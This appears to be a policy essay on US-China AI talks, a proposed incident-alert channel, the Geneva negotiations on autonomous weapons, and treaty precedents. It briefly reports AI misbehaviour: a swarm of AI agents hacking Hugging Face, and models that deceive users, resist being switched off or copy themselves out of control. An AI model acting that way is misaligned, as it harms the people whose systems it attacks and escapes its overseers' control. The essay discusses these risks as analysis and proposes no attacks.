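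The American security company FireEye tried to measure the effect in *Red Line Drawn* (2016). It tracked 72 hacking groups that it believed were working from China, and found that the number of networks they broke into fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. However, the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. FireEye pointed to several earlier causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and the American decision in May 2014 to charge five Chinese army officers with hacking. The count also leaves out any intrusions that FireEye missed, so part of the decline could reflect hackers getting better at avoiding detection.

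The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. A month later the US Justice Department charged two men with stealing from dozens of companies in association with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. China denied the accusation. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and much of the hacking had moved from army units to civilian contractors who hid their work better.

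So for two or three years, the accord probably added to a decline that had already begun. Private companies could see some of the violations for themselves, an advantage that most promises about AI lack.

A similar quarrel has started over AI. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew, and Beijing called the accusation groundless (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). If Chinese officials knowingly supported the copying, that too arguably broke the 2015 promise, although lawyers disagree about whether a model's answers are anyone's intellectual property.

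### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The US called the discussion candid and constructive, and said it had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI. China also called the discussion constructive, but said it had complained about American restrictions on Chinese technology. The two sides issued no joint text and set no date for another meeting.

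The clash over the agenda was one reason the talks stalled, and the mismatch between the delegations may have been another. Technology specialists from the White House and the State Department led the American side, while a diplomat in charge of relations with North America led the Chinese side. China suspended the separate nuclear talks in July, and by the autumn it had little reason to bargain with an administration that was about to leave office. The second round never took place under Biden.

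The two presidents nevertheless agreed on one point when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. Both sides gave up little by agreeing, because the United States had already adopted the same policy in 2022 and nobody had shown that China planned to let a computer launch its missiles.

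The Lima statement still allows AI to produce or filter the satellite and radar warnings that a president depends on when deciding, within minutes, whether to retaliate. Congress was slightly more specific in December 2024, when it adopted a policy that AI should not compromise how the armed forces validate orders from their commanders.

### Beijing and Washington, 2026

According to Lim and Kok, Trump and Xi discussed an official dialogue on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, but did not formalise it. The presidents adopted a slogan for relations in general, a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", which Chinese officials have used since.

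AI came up again in New York on 20 September, when Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng for trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. China's Commerce Ministry called this the first dialogue on AI between the two sides, though officials had already met in Geneva.

Four days later Xi told Trump at the White House that the two countries should each develop their own strengths instead of guarding against each other, and work together to stop people from misusing AI. According to Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Trump replied that AI concerned humanity's future and that the two countries should keep talking about it. But Trump also said during the visit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

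Each government then published its own account of the agreement. The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) late on 25 September. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the fact sheet announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, which would next meet by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced the same two things and said the next round would be in November.

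The two governments' accounts differed most clearly over what to call the technology. The White House announced that both sides would use "super intelligence", or SI, which is Trump's preferred term. Xinhua did not mention this and kept writing "artificial intelligence". The difference is harmless as long as both governments use the two terms for the same thing. But most researchers use "superintelligence" only for AI that surpasses people, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident with an ordinary model could argue that the model was not superintelligence.

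China's foreign ministry also announced that the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). This could matter as much as the AI channel, because the other side's officers would probably be the first to encounter a malfunctioning military system.

### What would set off an alert?

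Bessent has described the incident channel only in general terms. In September he spoke of incidents that could threaten national security, and in November he spoke of prompt warnings about serious incidents involving either side's models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

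Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to someone involved in the negotiations. In its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the agenda for the November talks starts with defining a major risk and a severe loss of control. The two sides would then decide which incidents a government must report, how soon, with what information, and what should happen if it fails to report one. This plan is more demanding than anything American officials have described in public, and it goes beyond a normal hotline.

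In July 2026, a swarm of 700 AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and the case shows why the definitions matter. If the channel covered only direct threats to the other country, Washington would not have had to tell Beijing, since the victim was not Chinese. If it covered any serious loss of control, Washington would have had to report the attack, and Beijing would have learned something about what OpenAI's agents could do. American officials would therefore have reasons to prefer the narrow definition, but the broad one would be more useful to Chinese officials because the next swarm might attack a Chinese bank.

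Governments also have to find out about an incident before they can report it. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the plan lacks any role for private companies. Since January 2026, a California law has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. Fifteen days is far too long for a warning between nuclear powers. China's cybersecurity rules require network operators to report serious incidents within hours, but the operators first have to recognise an AI accident as a serious incident.

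Earlier hotlines have a poor record. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon. Even a working line may go unanswered, because Chinese officers have little freedom to discuss a crisis before the party's leaders have decided what to say. An AI incident could spread faster than those leaders can meet.

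Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful. He argues that the channel requires only that the two countries admit they are vulnerable to the same accidents, not that they trust each other. His argument is persuasive when a model has plainly escaped from its owner, but less so when Beijing must decide whether an American model attacked a Chinese network by accident or on orders, since a spy agency would also call a deliberate attack an accident. Prompt, detailed warnings would help, as would a record of earlier warnings that proved true.

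### Human control in Shenzhen

In an interview carried by AsiaOne, Bessent gave two versions of what Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen about military AI. In the first, humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, neither side should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

Read literally, the first version would ban the automatic guns on American and Chinese warships, which can shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could approve each shot. Neither navy is likely to have given those up. The second version would let a general order an attack and leave a thousand drones to choose their own targets, because a human had launched the operation. The presidents probably meant something closer to this weaker version.

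Even the stronger version might change little in the United States, because Pentagon policy already requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". China's armed forces have not published an equivalent, so a similar public rule from Beijing would be a real gain.

The Chinese accounts do not mention military decisions. Xinhua's English report has Xi calling on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", which could apply equally to civilian systems such as chatbots. The longer Chinese report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), adds that Trump named super intelligence, farm goods and energy as areas for closer cooperation. Chinese reports of summits often leave things out, so the omission doesn't show that Bessent was wrong. But nobody can hold Xi to a commitment on military decisions that he has not published.

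Trump gave yet another account. On the day of the meeting he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A day later he told reporters at the White House that he and Xi had agreed to draw up joint safety rules for AI, according to Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026). No such rules have appeared. He may oppose global rules but accept rules between the two powers, which would fit his policy elsewhere.

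### Has the dialogue met again?

In a speech nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the new dialogue to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also said that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries. An editorial in the state-run China Daily agreed that dialogue was needed but accused Washington of contradicting itself by restricting technology exports. That complaint became stronger when the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules days before the summit.

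There is no clear public evidence that the promised November round took place. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published five days after the Shenzhen meeting, still described it as scheduled for that month. Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue, so officials may count the presidents' conversation as progress. But neither his account nor the Chinese ones mention a separate session, a list of participants or any results. Xi said in Shenzhen that the two countries' teams needed to keep up with their leaders.

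The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026. Trade will probably take up most of their meeting. Ng (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the presidents have yet to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each country, and that their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. They also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. If that plan named an office for the incident channel, the Miami meeting would do more for AI security than the Shenzhen meeting did.

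On the five levels of commitment, the steps since 2024 come out as follows.

| Step | What the governments published | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Separate accounts with different complaints | Talks |
| Lima, November 2024 | The same commitment in both accounts | Joint statement |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Nothing specific on AI | Talks about holding talks |
| Washington, September 2026 | Separate accounts that agree on a dialogue and a channel | Talks, with a promised confidence-building measure |
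| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No shared text; the military promise appears only in American remarks | Less than a joint statement |

The Shenzhen understanding is broader than the Lima statement but ranks lower because only one side has described it. The September agreement is the most useful of the five because both governments have publicly acknowledged agreeing to it, and it could become a working confidence-building measure without a treaty, a Senate vote or inspections.

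### What could rivals safely share?

Some exchanges of good practice on testing carry risks. In a 2025 study, Bucknall and colleagues judged areas for joint research by how far cooperation could advance dangerous abilities, reveal sensitive information, or give a rival an opening to do harm. They rated verification methods and shared protocols as the most suitable areas. They were more cautious about shared infrastructure and about evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do.

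The reasons for that order are fairly clear. Engineers can discuss how to check a claim about a data centre without discussing how to build a better model. A protocol, such as a procedure for shutting down a misbehaving model, is mostly a list of steps that each side would like the other to follow. Each side would have to worry that the other had hidden a back door in shared infrastructure. Evaluations are awkward because a good test of whether a model can design a pathogen contains expert knowledge about designing pathogens, and the results show where a country's best models are strong or weak.

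Some parts of Bessent's agenda are safer to share than others. American and Chinese officials could safely compare when a developer should run tests, who should see the results, and what result should delay a release. They should be much more careful about exchanging test questions on biology or hacking. The risk of sharing tests for whether a model deceives its users or resists being switched off is between these two. Those tests reveal less about weapons, and each government would benefit if the other's developers used them.

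Scholars at the Brookings Institution have argued for such modest aims since before the Geneva talks. In *A Roadmap for a US-China AI Dialogue* (2024), Ryan Hass and Graham Webster advised the two governments to focus on military uses of AI and practical cooperation, and to keep to what was possible. A small technical exchange fits that advice well. The governments would not have to agree on democracy or chip exports, and a dispute over another issue would disrupt a meeting of engineers less than it would a summit.

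Chinese commentators tend to hope for more. Yuyuan Tantian's agenda includes consequences for a government that fails to report an incident, and a larger role for other countries in the discussion. In Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told ABC News that he saw the September plans for regular contact between officials as an attempt to make stability more durable.

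The modest approach, an exchange of methods, is the better starting point because the larger plans depend on definitions that only technical work can supply. Specialists from Brookings and Tsinghua could not agree on the meaning of "loss of control" even in a joint glossary, so diplomats will not settle it quickly. But an exchange of methods does not restrain either country. If it went on for years without producing a definition or a reporting rule, the Chinese scholars who suspect that safety talks are meant to slow China down would have reason to question their purpose, as would the Americans who think Beijing uses the talks to learn about American models.

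### What do these steps mean for rights?

The published AI commitments from 2024 and 2026 contain no promise about human rights. Most of them also do little direct harm to anyone's rights, because they apply to governments rather than the public.

The risk lies in how officials interpret "misuse". Xi wants the two countries to prevent it together, and Yuyuan Tantian's list of public dangers includes deepfakes that weaken social trust. American officials would probably think of a terrorist asking for help with a virus, while Chinese officials might also think of a fake video mocking a party leader. If the incident channel carried the names of people who had misused a model, either government could use it to find critics abroad.

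Negotiators could avoid this by limiting alerts to facts about the system: which model is involved, what it did, which networks it reached, and how to stop it. Requests for information about a suspect would go through the ordinary legal process, where a court or ministry can refuse them if the case is political.

The Shenzhen understanding protects people less than it seems to. A soldier who approves targets from a computer's list, one every few seconds, is involved in the decision but has not judged whether each target is lawful. International law requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid excessive harm to civilians. A useful rule would require that the soldier have enough time and information to make these judgments, and would specify who is responsible if the attack was illegal. The understanding has no published text that victims or courts could rely on.

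### How to tell whether the promises are real

A shared text would be the easiest evidence of an agreement to produce. The two governments produced one in 2015 and again in Lima, so they could publish a sentence on military AI in both languages if they agreed on one. If they have not done so by the end of the Miami meeting, the most likely explanations are that the presidents agreed on less than Bessent described, or that Xi does not want to be held to what they agreed.

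A working channel would also leave evidence. Each government would name an office that answered at any hour, and the two offices would run drills. Operators of the Washington-Moscow hotline exchange test messages every hour, so they would notice a fault long before a crisis.

Washington and Beijing could copy much of the reporting rule from a treaty they have both joined. In April 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl disaster until after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. Five months later governments adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others at once of a nuclear accident that could endanger them. It lists what the notice should contain, including the time, place and likely cause. An AI version would need different details, such as whether the model could still copy itself, and each country would need a law requiring its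 companies to report quickly enough.

A warning that embarrassed the government sending it would be the hardest evidence of cooperation to fake. Suppose a Chinese company lost control of a model and Beijing told Washington within hours, before American intelligence had noticed. Beijing would give up some prestige and perhaps some secrets in return for a lower risk of retaliation. The channel for such warnings would also have to stay open during political disputes, because China has suspended talks with the United States over Taiwan before. If it closed after the next arms sale to Taiwan, the two governments would lose it when they were most likely to mistake a malfunction for an attack.

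## Can wider negotiations or coalitions succeed where the major powers hold back?

While Trump, Xi and Putin were meeting in Shenzhen, diplomats in Geneva were arguing over whether to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed these weapons for thirteen years, and most want binding rules. On 21 November 2026, they agreed to spend two more years on a text that may be voluntary.

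Countries that want stricter rules than the major powers will accept can keep negotiating with them or go ahead without them. The Geneva talks are the best test so far of patient negotiation on AI. The evidence on going ahead without the major powers comes mostly from older treaties, especially those on landmines and the ozone layer.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon they want to ban or restrict. They decided in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and later set up a group of government experts. In 2019 they affirmed eleven guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. In 2023 they told the experts to draft the elements of an "instrument" without deciding whether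 it would be binding. By September 2026, 76 states had accepted the experts' draft as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

The parties to the CCW decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal. The countries with the biggest armies stay in the talks because nobody can outvote them. In 1995 the parties agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before armies had adopted them, and the United States, Russia and China all joined, but those lasers mattered little to any army. The most recent protocol dates from 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

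The UN General Assembly has no such rule. On 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee adopted a resolution urging the CCW's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The vote was 163 to five, with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The resolution is only a recommendation, and an "instrument" could be anything from a treaty to a set of guidelines, so not all 163 states necessarily want a binding treaty.

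Three weeks later the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots reported that 98 states supported a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Jurist describes the same 98 as either supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Automated Decision Research, a monitor linked to the campaign, counts 130 supporting states, but it includes any government that has expressed general support since its monitoring began. The count of 98 is probably the better guide to who would negotiate now.

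### What the governments want

The United States argues that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons and that any new rules should be voluntary. It went to Geneva proposing five more years of talks towards a non-binding agreement, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). A month earlier, the Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command.

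Russia also considers existing law sufficient. In a 2024 paper, it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests and do so by consensus.

China sounds much closer to the majority. It supports negotiating a binding treaty "when the conditions are mature", in the words of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025). Before that, it wants agreement on what the treaty would cover, and its own definition is very narrow. In 2022 China proposed banning only weapons that meet five conditions at once:

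- The weapon is lethal.
- Nobody can intervene while it operates.
- Nobody can switch it off.
- It kills indiscriminately.
- It changes its own behaviour in ways that people do not control.

The ban would cover only weapons that meet all five conditions in its definition, so a drone that hunted people on its own but had an off switch would be allowed. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) observes that the definition leaves out many of the systems China is developing. Few armies would want a weapon that met all five conditions, so China would give up almost nothing. China abstained on the 2025 version of the UN resolution.

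Humanitarian officials want a broader ban. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, along with any that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, takes a similar position and would also limit where, for how long and against what targets armies may use other autonomous weapons.

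Their case is that the law requires an attacker to make judgements about civilians, and a commander who can't predict what a weapon will do can't make those judgements. If the weapon then kills the wrong people, a court may not find anyone who intended it.

Defenders of existing law can reasonably reply that a commander who launches such a weapon is already breaking the law, and that a good sensor may recognise a civilian better than a frightened soldier. But each army reviews the legality of its own new weapons, and the major powers disclose little about these reviews, so foreign governments and victims have almost no way to find out whether an army is applying the law it says is sufficient.

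### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's parties opened their review conference on Monday 16 November. Russia objected to the agenda and kept out observers, including the EU, so delegates had to negotiate informally behind closed doors. They started from a draft by the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, under which they would negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. A clear majority supported the draft, according to Løvold (2026), who traced what happened to its wording over the week in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

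| Time | What the draft would have governments do |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" (not agreed) a protocol or "instrument" (not agreed) |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term nobody could explain |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
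| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Løvold favours a treaty, but other reports describe the same result. The experts will draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether it should be binding. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that supporters of a treaty gave way in the last hours of the talks because they feared leaving with nothing.

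Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result "a significant step forward". That description is generous, because although drafting an instrument goes slightly further than drafting the elements of one, any party can still block the text in 2028. Of the five levels of commitment, thirteen years of work have produced talks and a joint statement, the guiding principles of 2019.

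Russia and the United States were not alone in resisting binding rules. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports two EU diplomats as saying that Britain, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Israel did too. EU members would have struggled to agree on a common position even if Russia had let the EU speak. Austria, Belgium and Ireland helped lead the push for a treaty, while France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts and Germany avoided the word "protocol".

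Supporters could take the text to another forum. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, but its supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. Russia never joined, and the United States signed but did not ratify. A vote can therefore overcome a blocked consensus, and a major power may join later. But the treaty regulates arms exports, which restricts an army much less than giving up a weapon would.

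### What the summits and the United Nations produced

Governments have also tried declarations, which they do not have to ratify. Four of the meetings below dealt with AI in general and three with its military use.

| Meeting | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Declined | Signed |
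| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed |
| The Hague, February 2023 (military) | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, September 2024 (military) | Signed | Declined |
| A Coruña, February 2026 (military) | Declined | Declined |

The general summits had practical results. Before the one in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to publish how they would handle severe risks from their models. The military meetings lost support as their texts became more specific. About 60 countries endorsed the document from the military meeting in Seoul, but only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña signed the one there. Russia signed none of the three military texts.

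Jin, an analyst quoted in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, says both governments feared rivals would break rules nobody could verify and found the text too vague to be worth signing. The declaration is not binding, so the fear of cheating is an odd reason to refuse it. China's record suggests that the choice of forum also matters. In September 2024 it declined the Seoul document, which called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but two months later Xi affirmed the same principle with Biden in Lima. Beijing may prefer to make such promises directly to Washington because it gets something in return.

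In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It appointed the experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Neither body deals with military AI. The panel may assess evidence but not prescribe policy, and the Dialogue ends with a summary by its chairs that binds no one. Still, rivals are unlikely to hold back unless they agree on how great the danger is. An independent panel could help them agree, though the American vote against the appointments makes that harder.

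### The landmine ban

The landmine campaign began with the same frustration that treaty supporters felt in Geneva. In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened the rules on mines but could not agree to ban them. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a ban, and 122 did. The United States had asked for exceptions, including one for the mines protecting South Korea, and stayed out when the others refused. Russia and China never joined either.

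Treaty members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade in them has almost stopped. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013. Some of this would have happened anyway, because wars ended and clearance teams were already at work. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty. But the ban also gave armies outside the treaty a reason to avoid a weapon that most of the world considered shameful.

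The stigma against mines did not stop Russia, which has laid them across much of eastern and southern Ukraine since 2022. By 2024 yearly casualties worldwide were above 6,000 again. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine ban treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus, and they saw no reason to give up a cheap defence that Russia kept. Ukraine announced it was suspending its membership, a step the treaty does not provide for.

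Autonomous weapons would be a harder case than mines. Mines were a minor weapon for most armies, whereas drones have become central to the war in Ukraine. Campaigners would also find it harder to shame violators, because a mine in a field is evidence of who broke the rules, while the wreck of a drone may not show whether a person or a program chose the target.

### The Montreal Protocol

In 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It now has 198 parties, including every member of the UN, and they have phased out almost all of the chemicals it covers.

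The Montreal Protocol, which restricted ozone-depleting chemicals, had three advantages over the landmine ban. First, members stopped buying the chemicals from non-members, and later stopped selling the chemicals to non-members and buying products containing them from those countries, so a country outside the treaty would lose customers and suppliers. Second, poorer countries got an extra ten years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after richer countries had agreed to set up the fund. Third, companies that made the old chemicals, such as DuPont, were developing substitutes to sell instead.

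The United States also supported the treaty from the start, so no one had to use the trade rules to coerce the strongest power. American officials estimated that, even if no other country acted, restricting the chemicals would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits worth more than a trillion dollars, mostly by preventing skin cancer.

Cheating could also be detected from outside the country by sampling the air, which cannot reveal a secretly trained AI model. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned chemical were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and emissions fell.

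### Why outsiders joined one treaty and not the other

A simple calculation helps to explain the difference. Suppose that a country would lose M if it could no longer trade a product with anyone, that members of a club hold a share s of that trade, and that the club offers aid worth F. The country gives up C by accepting the club's rules. It gains by joining if:

s × M + F > C

If M is 50, F is 10 and C is 30, the country should join once the club holds more than 40% of the trade. Each new member raises the club's share, which makes the next country more likely to join. If C is 200, the country stays out even if everyone else joins, because the left side can't exceed 60.

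The numbers are invented, but the two treaties fit the pattern. The ozone treaty's trade rules and fund raised the left side, and substitutes lowered C. Countries that stayed out of the landmine ban risked little except embarrassment, and C was high for any government that expected to fight a land war. When Russia invaded Ukraine, C rose for Russia's neighbours, and five of them withdrew from the ban.

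Washington and Beijing both put C very high for frontier AI, because they see the best models as a source of economic and military power. A club could do better with narrower rules, such as rules on synthetic DNA, which a terrorist might order to build a pathogen with a model's help. If members bought DNA only from suppliers that screened their orders, foreign suppliers would have to screen or lose those customers. Screening costs little, and the White House already favours it. It also doesn't require anyone to read people's conversations with a chatbot.

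### What can middle powers withhold or offer?

In January 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that middle powers should act together instead of each seeking favour from a great power. Countries other than the United States and China produce more than half of the world's economic output, so in theory they have considerable influence.

They have used access to their markets more than any other asset. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. American companies will evidently accept some European rules to keep European customers. But the US government can retaliate. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital companies, and Canada dropped the tax within days.

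The chip supply chain looks like a stronger source of leverage. It depends on ASML in the Netherlands, TSMC in Taiwan, Japanese makers of light-sensitive coatings, German makers of precision mirrors and South Korean makers of memory. If their governments all refused to supply a country, it would struggle for years to build advanced chips. But so far the Netherlands and Japan have used this power against China, alongside the United States. Using it against the United States would be far more dangerous for these governments, because ASML makes parts of its machines in California, and Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American military support.

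Talent is the hardest thing for a coalition to withhold. Many leading researchers come from Canada, Britain, France and India, but the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects everyone's freedom to leave their country. A coalition that respects rights could therefore offer researchers better jobs at home but could not forbid them to work in San Francisco.

Middle powers could offer AI developers common standards. If twenty countries accepted the same safety test, a developer that passed it once could sell in all of them. Both American and Chinese companies would benefit, and their governments would not have to sign anything. Middle powers could also supply neutral inspectors, whom the two governments might trust more than each other's.

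### A plan to stop superintelligence without the superpowers

The boldest recent plan is *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Alex Amadori, Gabriel Alfour and two colleagues. They argue that middle powers lose whichever way a race to superintelligence ends. If the developers lose control, everyone may die, and if one superpower succeeds, the rest of the world will depend on its goodwill. The plan would work as follows:

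1. Members accept limits on their own AI development and let others check them.
2. They stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them.
3. If a non-member crosses an agreed line in its research, all members respond together. They begin with tighter export controls and move through sanctions and embargoes to complete economic isolation.
4. In an extreme case, members treat the attempt to build superintelligence as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to defend themselves.

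Members would act together so that a superpower could not punish them one at a time. They would also announce their penalties in advance to make the threat more believable. The coalition could start small and gain influence as it grew, much as the ozone treaty did.

The plan's weak point is the first confrontation. Canada gave up a tax within days, so it is hard to imagine Canada joining an embargo of the United States, which buys about three-quarters of Canadian exports. A few large members would have to hold firm despite serious harm to themselves, and every government would be tempted to leave that to the others.

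The claim of self-defence is weak in law as well as dangerous. The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments and lawyers extend this to an attack that is about to happen, but training a model is not an attack in any usual sense. A threat of force is also hard to believe when the country training the model has nuclear weapons.

The coalition would not automatically respect rights either. The plan leaves compliance checks to a separate set of rules and cites the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues as a model. Members would impose that draft's research bans and monitoring of researchers on their own citizens, possibly for years before any superpower joined.

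Others want middle powers to do almost the opposite. In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and several co-authors proposed that these countries pool money, computing power and researchers to build their own advanced AI, with stronger safeguards. Governments would find it much easier to win voters' support for this than for an embargo. It would give them something to bargain with, but it could also add another competitor to the race.

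### Could a rights-respecting club shape the major powers?

A coalition of middle powers would probably have real influence over AI products but very little over military uses of AI. Companies that want to sell in Europe, Japan or Brazil have to follow the rules there, and often find it cheaper to build one version for all markets. Such rules could require tests for dangerous abilities, reports of serious accidents, and a way for people to complain. China and the United States would not have to agree to them, although the United States could make the rules expensive to keep and has already shown that it will try.

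The same club could adopt a treaty on autonomous weapons by vote. It would mostly bind countries that do not build the most advanced ones, and Russia's neighbours would be reluctant to join after their experience with landmines. But it would protect people from their own governments in a field the Council of Europe's AI convention leaves out, and it would give courts and campaigners a published standard that is clearer than the understanding from Shenzhen. If members allowed defensive systems that shoot down missiles and banned only weapons that hunt people, fewer would feel forced to leave in a crisis.

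A coalition without the United States or China could not limit the companies that matter most in frontier AI, but it could have a draft agreement ready for later negotiations. After Chernobyl, diplomats negotiated a convention on reporting nuclear accidents, which the Soviet Union signed. They could start from voluntary guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published and governments had largely ignored.

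## Can pressure bring a rival to agree?

On 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, a new American rule took effect that makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad. Some American strategists recommend this combination of talking to Beijing about safety and cutting off the computing power it needs to catch up. Others have suggested offering chips in return for safety promises, or threatening to sabotage any AI project that could let one country dominate the rest.

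### Talks with maximum pressure

Chris McGuire led AI policy towards China on Biden's National Security Council. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, he argues that Beijing worries more about falling behind the United States than about terrorists with dangerous models. He puts China eight months behind and expects that, as long as its leaders think they can close that gap, they will refuse real limits and use safety talks to ask for chips.

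McGuire would therefore keep the talks narrow and tighten export controls as far as possible. He estimates that Chinese firms will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms this year, so closing the loopholes in the controls could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. If China were that far behind, he argues, it would fear American AI enough to want limits on it, even if it had to accept limits on its own AI. It would also keep its word, because the United States would use its superior models to catch cheating.

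The plan does not ensure that the United States would limit itself too. McGuire says the hacking power of AI models doubles every four months. At that rate, an eight-month lead means models four times as capable, and a 24-month lead means models 64 times as capable. A government that far ahead would have little reason to limit itself, and China could not check on the United States as well as the United States could check on China. In 1964 Moscow refused a missile freeze that would have preserved an American lead, and it signed one only after catching up.

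Iran is a better precedent for McGuire, up to a point. Sanctions cut its oil exports by about half after 2011 and helped bring it to the 2015 nuclear deal, but Iran agreed only after Washington accepted that it could keep enriching some uranium. When Trump left the deal in 2018, he began a campaign that was also called "maximum pressure" to get a stricter one. Iran did not agree to one, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, far above the 2015 deal's limit of 3.67%.

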